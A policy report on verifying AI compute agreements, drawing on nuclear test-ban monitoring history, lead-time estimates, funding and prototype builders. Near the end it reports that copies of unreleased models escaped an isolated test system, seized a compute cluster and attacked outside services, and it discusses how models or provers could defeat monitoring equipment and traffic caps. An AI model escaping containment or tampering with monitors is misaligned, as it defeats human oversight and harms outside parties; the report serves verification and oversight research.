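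A company could start trial inspections soonest, because it doesn't need a foreign government's permission. The companies that endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* have asked for verification tools and own clusters where they could test them. A company that acts as both verifier and inspected party would mostly find practical faults, so an outside team should act as the verifier and an outside referee should plant the violations.

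Researchers without a cluster can rehearse parts of the procedure in a data center in Sunnyvale, California. Lucid Computing's *Lab Access Program* offers free use of a cabinet there to qualified researchers who promise to publish. The program suits trials of power meters, cables and physical audits, but it has no large training cluster, and Lucid does not guarantee access to AI chips.

Allied governments could add realistic disputes over access and national secrets. The United Kingdom and Norway have shown that such an exercise is possible even when one partner lacks the technology at issue. The exercise is limited because allies have less reason to suspect each other than rivals do. Inspectors and hosts in Norway became friendlier as the work went on, which helped them cooperate but could make either side less alert.

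An exercise between the United States and China would be the most valuable and the hardest to arrange. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the two countries agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI after their leaders met in Beijing in May 2026. But the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington issued no equivalent statement. According to the Carnegie commentary, binding agreements are probably out of reach for now, and it recommends that each country make progress on safety in parallel.

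The chemical weapons trials show how parallel work could lead to a shared system. West Germany, Britain, France, Canada and Egypt inspected their own sites and reported to the same negotiating conference. Similarly, the United States and China could each run the same exercise at home, then compare error rates and disputes. Neither would have much reason to believe the other's results at first, but they would find out whether they could agree on what to measure. A later exercise could take place in a third country, using a public model on ordinary commercial chips, so neither side would have to expose a secret model or a sensitive site.

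The Safe AI Forum's joint paper by Shih and colleagues covers the research that would have to accompany such exercises. It examines how to turn governance goals into concrete, checkable claims and how to advance "mutually trusted R&D" on verification. It also discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. The paper presents this work as preparation for more capable AI systems, which may need more ambitious controls, and says that public authorities and companies will have to help find acceptable arrangements.

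The information barrier is a useful precedent for such research. The British and Norwegian engineers considered a joint design essential, and each country built its own prototype of it. American and Chinese engineers could do the same with the device that hashes traffic from a network tap, then exchange prototypes and try to defeat them.

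## How research prepared the ground for nuclear test bans

An exercise can only test equipment that researchers have already developed, and the history of nuclear test bans shows how many years that development can take. The United States began a large research program on detecting secret tests in 1959. By 1963 it was using satellites to monitor the atmosphere and space for explosions, but states did not adopt a ban on all tests until 1996, and they have still not finished the monitoring network for that ban.

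### The Geneva experts' conference

In 1958 President Eisenhower wanted scientists to agree on how to detect violations before diplomats discussed a ban. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that experts could not settle a political question, but he agreed to the talks. The two governments never agreed on what the talks were for. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), the Soviets thought the experts were working out the details of a treaty that was sure to follow, while the Americans thought the experts were finding out whether a treaty was possible.

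The experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. They expected little trouble detecting tests in the air or the sea. A deeply buried test was harder because the only sign of it at a distance is seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. The experts had data from just one contained underground nuclear explosion, a small American test called Rainier. They accepted one way to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes the ground outward in all directions, so the first movement should be upward at every distant station, whereas the first movement from an earthquake should be downward at some stations.

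The smaller the tests a network had to identify, the more stations it needed. American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 to identify 90% of events the size of a 1-kiloton explosion. The Soviets proposed 100 to 110. The conference settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which was supposed to identify 90% of events of 5 kilotons or more. Estimates of how many events would remain unexplained ranged from 20 a year (Soviet) to 100 (American).

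This agreement lasted less than five months. In January 1959 the Americans presented data from new underground tests, which suggested that background noise often hid the first movement. They now thought the network's limit was nearer 20 kilotons than 5. Time reported that the United States now regretted its offer, while the Soviets had embraced the system as if it were their own idea.

Physicists at RAND then calculated that a bomb exploded in a large enough cavity might produce a signal up to 300 times weaker. The Soviets asked why a country that seriously wanted an agreement would spend time looking for ways to evade it.

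### The same data and two conclusions

American, British and Soviet scientists met again in late 1959 to study the new recordings. The historian Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, found that the Americans and Soviets disagreed about the instruments, the statistics and the theory, and that every scientist's position matched his nationality. For example, the Soviets left out stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometers from the explosion, where they considered readings unreliable, and the Americans included them. The two sides therefore drew different lines through the results. With *M* as the seismic magnitude and *Y* as the size of the explosion in kilotons, the formulas were:

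- American: *M = 3.65 + log Y*
- Soviet: *M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y*

The American and Soviet formulas differ by only about 0.1 in magnitude at 20 kilotons, but at 1 kiloton the American formula gives 3.65 and the Soviet one 4.2. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so the Americans concluded that a monitoring system would have to pick out a 1-kiloton test from among 25,000 earthquakes a year, while the Soviets put the number at 3,000.

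A formula published in 1981, which Richards and Zavales cite, gives a magnitude of 3.92 for a 1-kiloton test in Nevada, almost exactly halfway between the two. Other American estimates were much too pessimistic. In 1959 the Air Force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists knew the number was about zero.

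Defining the limit by seismic magnitude could also have made a treaty unequal. In 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which its experts equated with about 20 kilotons, and the Soviet Union accepted the threshold. But rock carries seismic waves better in some places than in others. Magnitude 4.75 turned out to correspond to about 10 kilotons in Nevada and 2.5 kilotons at the main Soviet test site, so the same limit would have been four times as strict for the Soviet Union.

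### Project Vela

The dispute persuaded the US government to pay for better science. In March 1959 a panel led by Lloyd Berkner recommended spending about $18 million a year on seismology, plus $12 million in each of two years on experimental explosions. National funding for the field had been about $0.7 million a year. The government provided the money for seismology, but it postponed the nuclear explosions indefinitely because it could not agree with the Soviets on safeguards against using them to develop weapons.

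On 2 September 1959 the Secretary of Defense gave the work to the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA), which issued its first work order a month later. The program, Project Vela, had three parts, which Defense Media Network lists as Vela Uniform for underground tests, Vela Sierra for detection from the ground, and Vela Hotel for satellites.

Vela Uniform's best-known product was a worldwide network of identical seismographs. Before then, stations had used different instruments and rarely shared their paper records. ARPA gave standard equipment to stations abroad, 75 by 1964 and 120 at the network's peak, according to *Seismograph Diplomacy* (2020). The Eastern Bloc, China and France did not take part. The network also recorded earthquakes, and its data helped establish the theory of plate tectonics.

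Vela also helped show how hard it would be to hide a test in a cavity. Engineers planned to build a cavity for a 100-ton explosion in a year, at a cost of $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not started digging the cavity, although they did not have to keep the project secret.

Satellites looked less promising at first. According to a history that ARPA commissioned in the 1970s, Herbert York insisted while he was the Pentagon's head of research that a space system was neither simple nor cheap. The Secretary of Defense did not approve even a modest satellite program until late 1960. The history concludes that the satellites turned out to be both simple and cheap.

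The United States signed and ratified the 1963 treaty before any Vela satellite was in orbit. The foreign ministers signed the treaty on 5 August, and it took effect on 10 October (Richards and Zavales give the 11th). Aviation Week dates the launch of the first pair of satellites to October, days after the treaty took effect. DARPA's *Vela* page says the launch came three days after the treaty "was signed", but this appears to confuse the signing with the date the treaty took effect.

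This weakens a claim by Tony Tether, a former director of the agency, who told Defense Media Network, "Only because of Vela Hotel did we sign up." The prospect of satellites may have reassured the US government, but it already had other ways to detect tests in the atmosphere, such as collecting radioactive debris. By April 1970 the United States had put six pairs of Vela satellites into orbit, according to *Satellite Systems*.

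### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

The Limited Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It contained no verification measures, because each side assumed it could detect such tests from outside the other's territory. The treaty allowed underground tests, and the nuclear states carried out more than 1,500 of them over the next three decades.

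Barth attributes the gap to the failure to agree on detection in 1959. American officials did give detection as their reason. In March 1962 the State Department told negotiators, in its *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation*, that monitoring underground tests still required an international control system. Writers have disagreed about who was to blame. Robert Gilpin, writing in 1962, accused the Soviet scientists of using specious arguments and "contrived technicalities". Barth, who read the verbatim records, found no sign that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, and thinks the Americans' doubts were equally sincere.

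Richards and Zavales agree that the perceived weakness of seismology did much to prevent a full ban, but they also describe political obstacles that better instruments would not have removed. In the winter of 1962–63, President Kennedy wanted eight to ten inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev, who feared espionage, offered two or three. Even if the two leaders had agreed on a number, Kennedy probably could not have won enough Senate votes. US military leaders also made their support for the limited treaty conditional on an extensive program of underground tests.

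The difference between the two offers may have mattered less than it seemed, because even three inspections a year would have made a long secret program risky for the Soviets. American experts by then expected no more than 10 to 15 unexplained events of magnitude 4.75 or above in the Soviet Union each year. Suppose one of 15 such events was a secret test. Three random inspections would have a 20% chance of visiting the right place, and ten would have a 67% chance. If the Soviets held one secret test a year for five years, the chance of inspecting at least one test site would be 67% with three inspections a year and over 99% with ten.

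Doubts about detection explain why negotiators could not defend a full ban in 1963, but not why it took until 1996 to agree on one. Research published from 1963 onward produced a method that solved most of the problem of telling explosions from earthquakes. When the two send equally strong waves through the earth's interior, the earthquake produces much stronger waves along the surface. Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the network designed in Geneva. The main obstacle for most of the next three decades was therefore political.

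### Twenty years of preparation by experts

Scientists from several countries continued to meet occasionally. After one such meeting in 1973, two Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that this would never produce a monitoring system, according to Console (2025), in *The GSE Story*. They wanted a permanent group with a political mandate. In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, with members from both sides of the Cold War, to design a worldwide exchange of seismic data. The group ran three large tests, mainly using natural earthquakes:

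| Test | What participants exchanged | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Short reports of when waves arrived and how strong they were | A trial across many countries, using the weather services' communication links |
| 1991 | Full recordings as well as reports | High-speed links and four data centers, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia |
| 1995–2000 | Continuous data for a single prototype center in Arlington | More than 50 countries taking part and daily bulletins, which covered 99,212 events in all |

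The third test was already running when diplomats finished negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. They used the group's results to write the rules for seismic monitoring. The treaty also provides for stations that detect radioactive material, low-frequency sound in the air and sound under water. Ringdal (1996), the group's scientific secretary, described seismic monitoring as the most developed of the four methods and attributed this largely to the group's work. Engineers also reused the prototype center's software, moving it in stages to the treaty organization's center in Vienna and finishing in 2002.

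### Building the network

The treaty calls for 321 stations and 16 laboratories, or 337 facilities in total. The CTBTO began work in March 1997 with nine staff and had 80 stations by 2005. Corden reported sensors at 280 sites in 2013. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* (Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna) counts 303 certified facilities by November 2021, or 90% of the total after 25 years. Progress slowed as the easier sites ran out, and NORSAR (2025), the Norwegian seismology institute, still put the number at about 300.

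The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. This is good evidence that it works, but North Korea announced its tests and had no reason to disguise them. The Cold War is a better comparison because the Soviet Union kept many of its tests secret. According to a book review from PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, researchers later checked the Norwegian array's recordings against American and Soviet test records and found that it "had them all".

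Despite good monitoring, the treaty is still not in force, because 44 named states must all ratify it first. The US Senate rejected it in 1999. Woo and Hoell say in *Leveraging the CTBT's verification provisions for promoting entry-into-force* that concerns about verification were central to that vote. Corden points out that senators also had to consider whether American weapons would stay reliable without tests. The monitoring network does not meet the strict definition of stage 5 on the readiness scale, because no state yet relies on it under an agreement in force.

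### From research to reliance

| What states needed | Research began | When it worked | Treaty | Time from research to treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites to detect tests in the atmosphere and space | 1959 | First pair in orbit, 1963 | Limited ban in force, 1963 | 4 years |
| A way to tell underground tests from earthquakes | 1959 | Late 1960s | Full ban adopted, 1996 | 37 years |
| Worldwide exchange of seismic data | 1976 | Full-scale trial, 1995 | Full ban adopted, 1996 | 20 years |
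| A complete monitoring network | 1997 (construction) | 90% certified by 2021 | Full ban not in force by late 2026 | No date yet |

Of the 37 years in the second row, the science took about a decade, and governments then took more than 25 years to use it in a full ban. The four years in the first row overstate how quickly research led to a treaty, since the treaty did not depend on the satellites. The 20 years in the third row include years of political stalemate, when the experts had little reason to hurry.

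### What carries over to AI

The most important difference is that a nuclear explosion sends a signal across borders. Norway could record Soviet tests from its own territory, so the United States could pay for research, collect data and improve its methods without Soviet permission. A computation sends no such signal, so the verifier depends on access or evidence from the prover. AI verification is therefore more like the on-site inspections that Kennedy and Khrushchev could not agree on than like the Vela satellites.

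AI equipment also changes much faster than the seismic waves that test-ban monitors had to detect. The expert group's members went from sending bulletins by telex to exchanging 3.1 megabytes of data a day in 1991, and the network now handles 36 gigabytes a day. Explosions kept producing the same kinds of waves, and old recordings stayed useful. AI companies replace their chips every few years and keep changing how they train models, so a 20-year program to perfect equipment for one kind of chip would finish long after companies had stopped using it. A detector that recognizes training from a chip's electric current may need new measurements for each generation, but the rules for sampling records at random would stay valid.

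Some of the mistakes of 1958 and 1959 would be easy to repeat. The experts fixed the size of a network using data from one explosion, and the Soviets then treated the result as binding. A pilot on a single rack of AI chips could produce error rates that look just as precise, so an agreement should include a procedure for revising its numbers. The Soviet scientists also decided which readings to exclude after seeing them, and the Americans objected. Verifiers and provers could avoid such a dispute by agreeing on the analysis beforehand. A cap on a data center's electricity use would repeat the problem with the magnitude limit, because it would let the state with more efficient chips do more computing.

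Research on evasion needs particular care. RAND's cavity theory correctly identified a weakness, but it alarmed negotiators years before anyone knew how hard such a cavity would be to build. This is another reason for attack tests of AI equipment to report how difficult and expensive each attack would be.

The Group of Scientific Experts is probably the easiest part to copy. It gave engineers from rival states a reason to work together for two decades, and they could use earthquakes as harmless practice. An AI group could practice on ordinary work with publicly available models. Nuclear disarmament specialists have tried to repeat the approach. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2019) describes consultations by VERTIC, a British verification organization, on a similar group for verifying disarmament. Brazil and Norway were developing a proposal for one within the United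 Nations in 2024, according to VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024). An AI group would need to produce results much faster than the original, which took eight years to run its first large test.

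## How much lead time an agreement would need

Countries may not be able to wait decades for a system to monitor an AI agreement. A 2026 report by IFP cites statements from the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that AI could fully automate AI research by 2028. Lead time is the time from a decision to prepare a method until an agreement could rely on it. Published estimates range from almost none to about five years, largely because they measure different things.

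### The published estimates

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, has the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029. The date makes the group's recommendation concrete and is not a forecast. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the scenario, says that getting the monitoring technology ready would take one to two years. The contributor has recommended grants to organizations building it. Friedman, a critic, says that by the scenario's own assessment, many essential systems do not exist yet.

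IFP sets out an order of work but gives no dates. A consortium of companies, government and philanthropists would set up shared hardware for testing, run prize competitions, and then build a pilot data center for expert attackers to test. IFP expects that a complete prototype will require a series of pilots, and leaves the consortium to decide when each technology has to be ready.

| Source and date | Estimate | What "ready" means | Main assumptions |
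|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Advisory Board, June 2025 | Today or the near future for some checks; two years to never for checks built into hardware | States can verify such things as the amount, use and location of computing power | Computing power is easier to measure than other inputs |
| *Verification for International AI Governance*, July 2025 | Not in 2025; yes after five years of serious effort | States can verify detailed rules on data center computing | Small sites matter, and rules may cover secret military work |
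| *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, undated, with figures for late 2025 | One year for the simplest measures; perhaps two for security features on chips | The measures are securely in place | AI does not greatly speed up the search for ways around them |
| Cankaya, June 2026 | Weeks or months | Equipment is in place at existing data centers | The design uses proven parts that suppliers can already deliver |
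| *Introducing Plan A*, July 2026 | One to two years | Each side can see what the other's data centers are doing | States have gathered almost all chips at sites open to auditors |
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Almost none | The US government can limit its own companies | Auditors have extensive access and the law backs them |
| IFP, 2026 | No date | A pilot data center runs frontier workloads verifiably at acceptable cost | Companies contribute hardware and expertise |

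Cankaya's figure is a design requirement, not a forecast of when the design will be finished. Two estimates for single components are in the same range as the other estimates. Scher and Thiergart expect a secure traffic limiter in less than two years, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a proof of concept for cryptographic proofs of training in about three years.

Clymer rates five measures by whether governments could put them securely in place with one year's notice:

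- **Removing the fast cables between racks:** yes.
- **Capping each rack's traffic:** yes, at about 100 kilobytes a second.
- **Rerunning a sample of outputs:** probably, although it is unclear whether this could keep hidden data below 1% of traffic.
- **Accounting for computing or memory in use:** probably practical, but with many snags and no robust demonstration.
- **Wiping memory:** maybe impractical, partly because firmware may conceal some of a rack's memory.

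Clymer later became more optimistic, but experience with memory wipes has been less encouraging. Amodo's first test took about 24 hours to wipe one rack, compared with Cankaya's estimate of tens of minutes for a group of servers without their drives. Estimates for unbuilt equipment are likely to change similarly once a pilot begins.

### What the Oxford report's five years means

The Oxford report rates six kinds of agreement, first as if states had put them into effect in 2025 and then after five years of serious effort:

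| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate data center computing | No | Yes |
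| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The political limits apply because a state that shares knowledge or chips has to accept the risk that the recipient will misuse them.

The report's second check is at five years, so a "yes" there does not mean the work would take that long. According to the report's abstract, verifying rules on data centers appears possible "within a few years". One scheme for doing so would need special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centers, plus a separate data center that both sides had inspected and could use to examine confidential records.

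The report also makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions. It assumes that an agreement may include detailed rules on secret military work, that developers can spread a training run over many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, and that algorithms may improve quickly. An agreement that exempted military systems, or covered only very large training runs, could be ready sooner.

### Why the estimates differ

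Some estimates cover only installation, while others also cover the work that comes before it. Cankaya's estimate of weeks or months starts when engineers have a design that works. The Oxford report's estimate of five years also includes inventing that design, testing it and persuading two governments to trust it.

The number of sites matters just as much. If one crew can install monitoring equipment on two racks per working day, 40 crews could finish a site of 1,000 racks in 13 working days, which meets Cankaya's target. The same crews would need about ten years to cover the world's present stock of AI chips, which is roughly equivalent to 202,000 racks if each rack has the computing power of 100 H100s.

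A third difference is how much the verifier trusts the prover. Lifland and colleagues' estimate of almost no lead time applies to the US government pacing its own companies. IFP also thinks domestic enforcement may be feasible now because companies fear legal action. An American court cannot punish a Chinese ministry for falsifying its records, so an international agreement needs equipment that can withstand a government trying to defeat it. Most of the extra time goes into building and testing that equipment.

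Lead time also depends on the rule being checked. Lui (2026) notes in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* that *AI 2040* would begin with checks that data centers only run models, and add checks on permitted training later. Lui considers the training checks arguably more demanding. Verification therefore has at least two lead times, and an agreement that allows some training may have to wait for the longer one.

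States do not have to wait for either if they accept cruder rules. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville) expects that a training pause agreed now would probably close data centers and depend on inspectors and satellites until better tools let the data centers reopen. Under such a treaty, the parties would lose computing for every month the tools took to develop, which would give them a reason to finish the tools but also make the treaty harder to accept.

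### The steps from a decision to a working system

Lead time has six main steps:

1. **Research.** Engineers settle the design and solve problems that would stop it from working. The pace depends on how many people are available. IFP says that barely 50 people work on technical AI verification worldwide, even by some optimistic measures, and Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, likewise describes a small group of engineers. At the top of Petrie and Aarne's estimate, an open design for flexHEG's guarantee processor would take 40 person-years. That would occupy all 50 people for almost ten months.
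2. **Pilot.** The parts work together on real AI hardware for long enough to reveal faults.
3. **Attack testing.** An independent team tries to defeat the system, and the engineers fix what it finds. If the fixes are large, the team has to start again.
4. **Manufacture.** Factories make the equipment, and both sides inspect samples.
5. **Installation.** Crews fit the equipment while each side watches for tampering.
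6. **Learning the normal rate of false alarms.** The parties record how often honest sites set off the alarms, so that they can recognize an unusual number.

A pilot cannot replace the last step. Suppose that the parties can tolerate one false alarm a month for every 1,000 racks. Even if the equipment raises no false alarms, the 3/*n* rule requires 3,000 rack-months of monitoring before they can be 95% confident that the rate is that low. A pilot with ten racks would take 25 years to reach that total, while 1,000 racks would take three months. The parties will therefore learn the true rate only after they have installed the equipment widely, and an agreement should allow for that in its early months.

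The schedule below shows how the steps might fit together. The durations are illustrative and assume steady funding and no failure serious enough to restart the design.

| Step | Retrofitted taps | New chips with built-in checks |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Months 0–6 | Months 0–12 |
| Pilot | Months 6–12 | Months 12–18, on reprogrammable chips |
| Attack testing and fixes | Months 12–21 | Months 18–30 |
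| Manufacture | Months 15–21 | Months 18–42, including final chip design |
| Installation | Months 21–27 | Months 42–72, as new chips replace old ones |
| Learning the false-alarm rate | Months 27–30 | Months 42–45, on the first chips delivered |

The taps take 30 months, rather than the 36 needed to do every step in sequence, because the factories start work before the attack tests end. If the attackers find a flaw in the hardware, the parties may have to scrap what the factories have already made. The nine months allowed for attack testing could also be too short, since Lucid's project to build and attack equipment on just two servers will take 18 months.

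Installing the taps in six months would take 40 crews for China's chips (about a million H100-equivalents) and about 800 for the world's. Those numbers are based on today's stock, but Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI computing power had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, it would be eight times larger by month 21, when the crews start. The number of racks would rise less because newer racks are more powerful, but retrofitting would still be a much bigger job. Builders could reduce it by leaving space for taps in new data centers, or by fitting the taps during construction once the design is stable.

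If work began in January 2027, the taps would be ready in mid-2029. That would be too late for an agreement in 2028, and in time for the one in *AI 2040* only if the two countries signed it in the second half of 2029. The first new chips would arrive in mid-2030.

### How quickly new chips would dominate

A built-in check becomes useful as the chips that have it replace those that do not. Set the stock on the day of the change at 1, and suppose that it grows by a factor *g* each year and that no chips retire. After *t* years the total is *gᵗ*, of which the old chips still make up 1. The share made since the change is therefore

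*1 − g⁻ᵗ.*

If the stock doubles each year, the share is 75% after two years. Epoch AI's growth figure gives a faster change:

| Growth per year | Share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to reach 95% | Time to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 50% | 75% | 88% | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3.3-fold | 70% | 91% | 97% | 2.5 years | 3.9 years |

The table shows shares of computing power. The share of chips with the check would rise more slowly, because each new chip does more work than an old one. Retiring old chips would speed up the change. Adoption by only some manufacturers would slow it down. If half of the new computing power had the check, every share in the table would be halved and could never exceed 50%.

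This calculation is often a reason for optimism about new hardware, but it starts only when the new chips ship, which is after 42 months in the schedule above. Even if the stock only doubled each year, the world would by then have 11 times today's computing power, all of it on chips without the check. If a company took one more year to add the check, it would leave far more chips without it.

The old chips would still be dangerous even as a small share of the total. At the rate assumed earlier, the million H100-equivalents China has now could complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in about a month, however many chips the rest of the world owned. An agreement with a fixed limit on training would have to require that the old chips be retrofitted, guarded or switched off.

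An agreement could also slow the spread of the new chips it depends on. *Introducing Plan A* describes joint American and Chinese control over the supply of new chips. If the two countries used that control to cut production, *g* would fall and old chips would remain the majority for longer. If they stopped production entirely, the share of chips with the new feature would never rise.

### Would AI researchers shorten the wait?

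AI is already good at some of the work involved. IFP reports that the length of software task that AI models can complete has been doubling roughly every seven months, and that Anthropic's models now significantly outperform people on a task that involves speeding up model training. In an open-ended project on an AI safety problem, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97% and two human researchers improved it by 23%, each working for five to seven days. In a simple forecast, the research organization METR projects that AI will do more than 99% of AI research and development tasks by 2032.

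The effect on overall progress is less clear. According to IFP, as of August 2026, Epoch AI's tests did not show AI capabilities improving faster than before, although Anthropic's own tests suggested that its recent Mythos models had improved faster. Verification is also harder for a model to work on than speeding up a program, because the model can measure a program's speed immediately and try to improve it, whereas nobody knows how secure a device is until capable attackers have tried to break it.

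AI would help most with research and software. If it made the research step in both schedules ten times faster, the taps would be ready after about 25 months instead of 30, and the new chips would reach 95% of the stock after 61 months instead of 72. Making the research a hundred times faster would save less than another month for the taps and about one more for the chips. Manufacturing, installation and collecting three months of false-alarm records would take as long as before. AI might speed up some of these steps too, for example by planning installation or designing chips, but they depend on physical work and waiting for events.

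AI would help attackers as well. IFP says that AI's capabilities in cyberattacks are doubling roughly every five months. The schedule for taps leaves nine months between the end of attack testing and the day an agreement can rely on the system. At that rate, attackers' capabilities would grow about 3.5-fold in the interval. Test results could therefore be out of date before the agreement starts, although a successful attack would not become 3.5 times as likely, especially against a simple device that runs no software. The parties would need to repeat attack tests for as long as the agreement lasted.

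The attacker might be an AI model rather than the prover. IFP reports that in July 2026, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of an isolated test system, take over one of the company's computing clusters and attack outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. A government could honor an agreement in full and still have models in its data centers that interfere with the monitoring equipment.

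Better algorithms could make verification equipment obsolete even if nobody attacks it. Traffic caps work because training needs much more communication than inference, and Clymer sees no fundamental reason for this to remain true. At the cap that Scher and Thiergart propose, one exchange of corrections for Llama 3.1 405B takes 75 days. Clymer thinks developers could plausibly compress such exchanges a hundredfold with more research, which would cut the time to 18 hours. Clymer also calculates that separate racks might need to combine their results only every four days. Together, these changes would let some training continue under the cap.

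Clymer expects that finding ways around the strictest measures would take at least a year if AI did not greatly speed up the research. Governments could use that year to prepare more robust features on the chips themselves. If AI made the search for workarounds five times faster, the year would shrink to about ten weeks. The chip features would not arrive five times faster, because most of their lead time goes into manufacturing. Clymer concludes that if an agreement starts while AI is rapidly improving itself, "all bets are off".

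AI helps attackers only in some respects. To tamper with a sealed rack, a prover still has to get tools into the building, and AI does little to speed that up. Verifiers can also use AI to search their own designs for flaws before installation and to help write mathematical proofs like those for FlashProve's protocol. These advantages are greatest for simple devices and for rules that do not depend on how training works. For example, a count of switched-off chips stays valid however much algorithms improve, while a method that recognizes training by its traffic may work only until people or AI systems develop a way to train with less traffic.

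## Who is paying for prototypes and who is building them

A 30-month schedule for retrofitted taps assumes steady funding, but the field has depended largely on one-off grants. The best-documented funding comes from a single round in 2024. Funders have since offered larger sums, but the amounts recipients received are harder to trace.

### The grants since 2024

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) invited proposals for flexHEG, the secure processor and enclosure that would check an AI chip's work. The call offered $1 million to $4 million and asked for prototypes within 12 months. Applicants normally had to publish their designs for anyone to use, and the fund was willing to pay extra for faster work.

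The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $4.1 million in recommended grants, slightly more than the offer. Of this, $2.7 million is from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype; $1 million is from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit; and $0.4 million is from the entrepreneur Blake Borgeson.

| Recipient | Amount recommended |
|---|---|
| Earendil (two projects, on security layers and standards) | $1,342,000 |
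| Amodo | $1,229,000 |
| University of Southern California | $512,000 |
| TamperSec | $461,000 |
| Oregon State University | $271,000 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | $233,000 |
| Mila, an AI institute in Quebec | $29,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $22,000 |

The fund warned that some of these grants might not go through. Tallinn's money went only to companies and made up 89% of what they were due to receive, so they depended heavily on one person. Longterm Wiki, a third-party database, records that Tallinn gave another $500,000 to Saturn Data in 2024 for flexHEG prototypes.

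The call's goal was to bring the necessary parts to level 6 or 7 on the nine-step technology readiness scale, which means a prototype working in realistic conditions. Two years later, the full flexHEG system is still only a design. The budget was small for that goal. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an open guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years, which costs $2.5 million to $10 million at $250,000 per engineer per year, and the processor is only one of the parts.

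In 2025 Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, offered $2 million to $10 million through its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, which was open until 6 June. The request favored firmware updates and retrofits over new chips. It sought prototypes of location checks, traffic limiters and power sensors, along with enclosures for NVIDIA chips and teams to attack whatever was built. The location check was meant to resist spoofing and be accurate to within about 100 to 500 kilometers.

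Longview Philanthropy also considered starting a dedicated flexHEG organization with a grant of $2 million to $10 million, and hoped it would produce working devices in two to three years. The budget for the whole call was in the same range, so that one organization could have used all of it. The call gives the planned total but not the awards, so it shows only what Longview wanted to fund.

The British government has the largest program, but most of it serves a purpose other than verifying international AI agreements. *Scaling Trust* describes nearly £50 million from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) for AI agents that can deal securely with each other on people's behalf. The program's centerpiece is the Arena, a UK site where ARIA says agents will run businesses in a small economy. Amodo is one of three partners building it. ARIA first planned to open the Arena in the third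 quarter of 2026 but now expects to open it in early 2027.

Some of the tools would also be useful for an agreement between states. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), the program's thesis, discusses proofs of computation, secure hardware and ways to show that a machine has erased its memory. ARIA told applicants that research on tamper-resistant hardware qualifies. ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere* lists a smaller project called "Hardware-Level AI Safety Verification", involving the University of Manchester. But a company checking another company's agent can usually rely on courts and contracts, so the program's products may not be built to withstand a hostile government.

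In 2026 funders turned to recruiting people. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, and the Center for AI Safety held the AViD workshop on 17 May alongside a major computer security conference. *AViD Workshop 2026* advertised several ways to enter the field:

- The organizers offered quick research grants, with a deadline of 8 June.
- Coefficient Giving, the large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, ran an incubator for people who wanted to found or join an organization. Applications closed on 16 June.
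- A group in Cambridge, England, planned a week-long hackathon where participants could pitch to funders and employers.

The announcement gives no amounts for the grants or the incubator. IFP's call for proposals, *The Launch Sequence*, offers authors $10,000 for each proposal it publishes and helps them find donors and a project leader. This could turn a good idea into a project, but someone else still has to pay for the engineering.

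### The builders

| Builder | Work | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Amodo | A pilot of network taps and recomputation on a rack of H200s, plus work on memory wipes, power analysis and traffic hashing | An early memory wipe; none from the full pilot |
| Lucid Computing | A testbed on two H100 servers, which a government-funded team will attack | None published yet |
| TamperSec | Enclosures for AI hardware | No public results from an independent attack |
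| RAND | Memory challenges and secure logging; it was hiring engineers in May 2026 to build prototypes | Detailed designs and analysis |
| MIRI | A design for retrofitted monitoring and a draft treaty | Designs on paper |
| University groups | Cryptographic proofs at Illinois and Birmingham, recomputation at Harvard, tamper detection at Worcester | Measurements of separate parts |
| Anthropic | FlashProve, which proves a model's outputs | Working software, with its code published |

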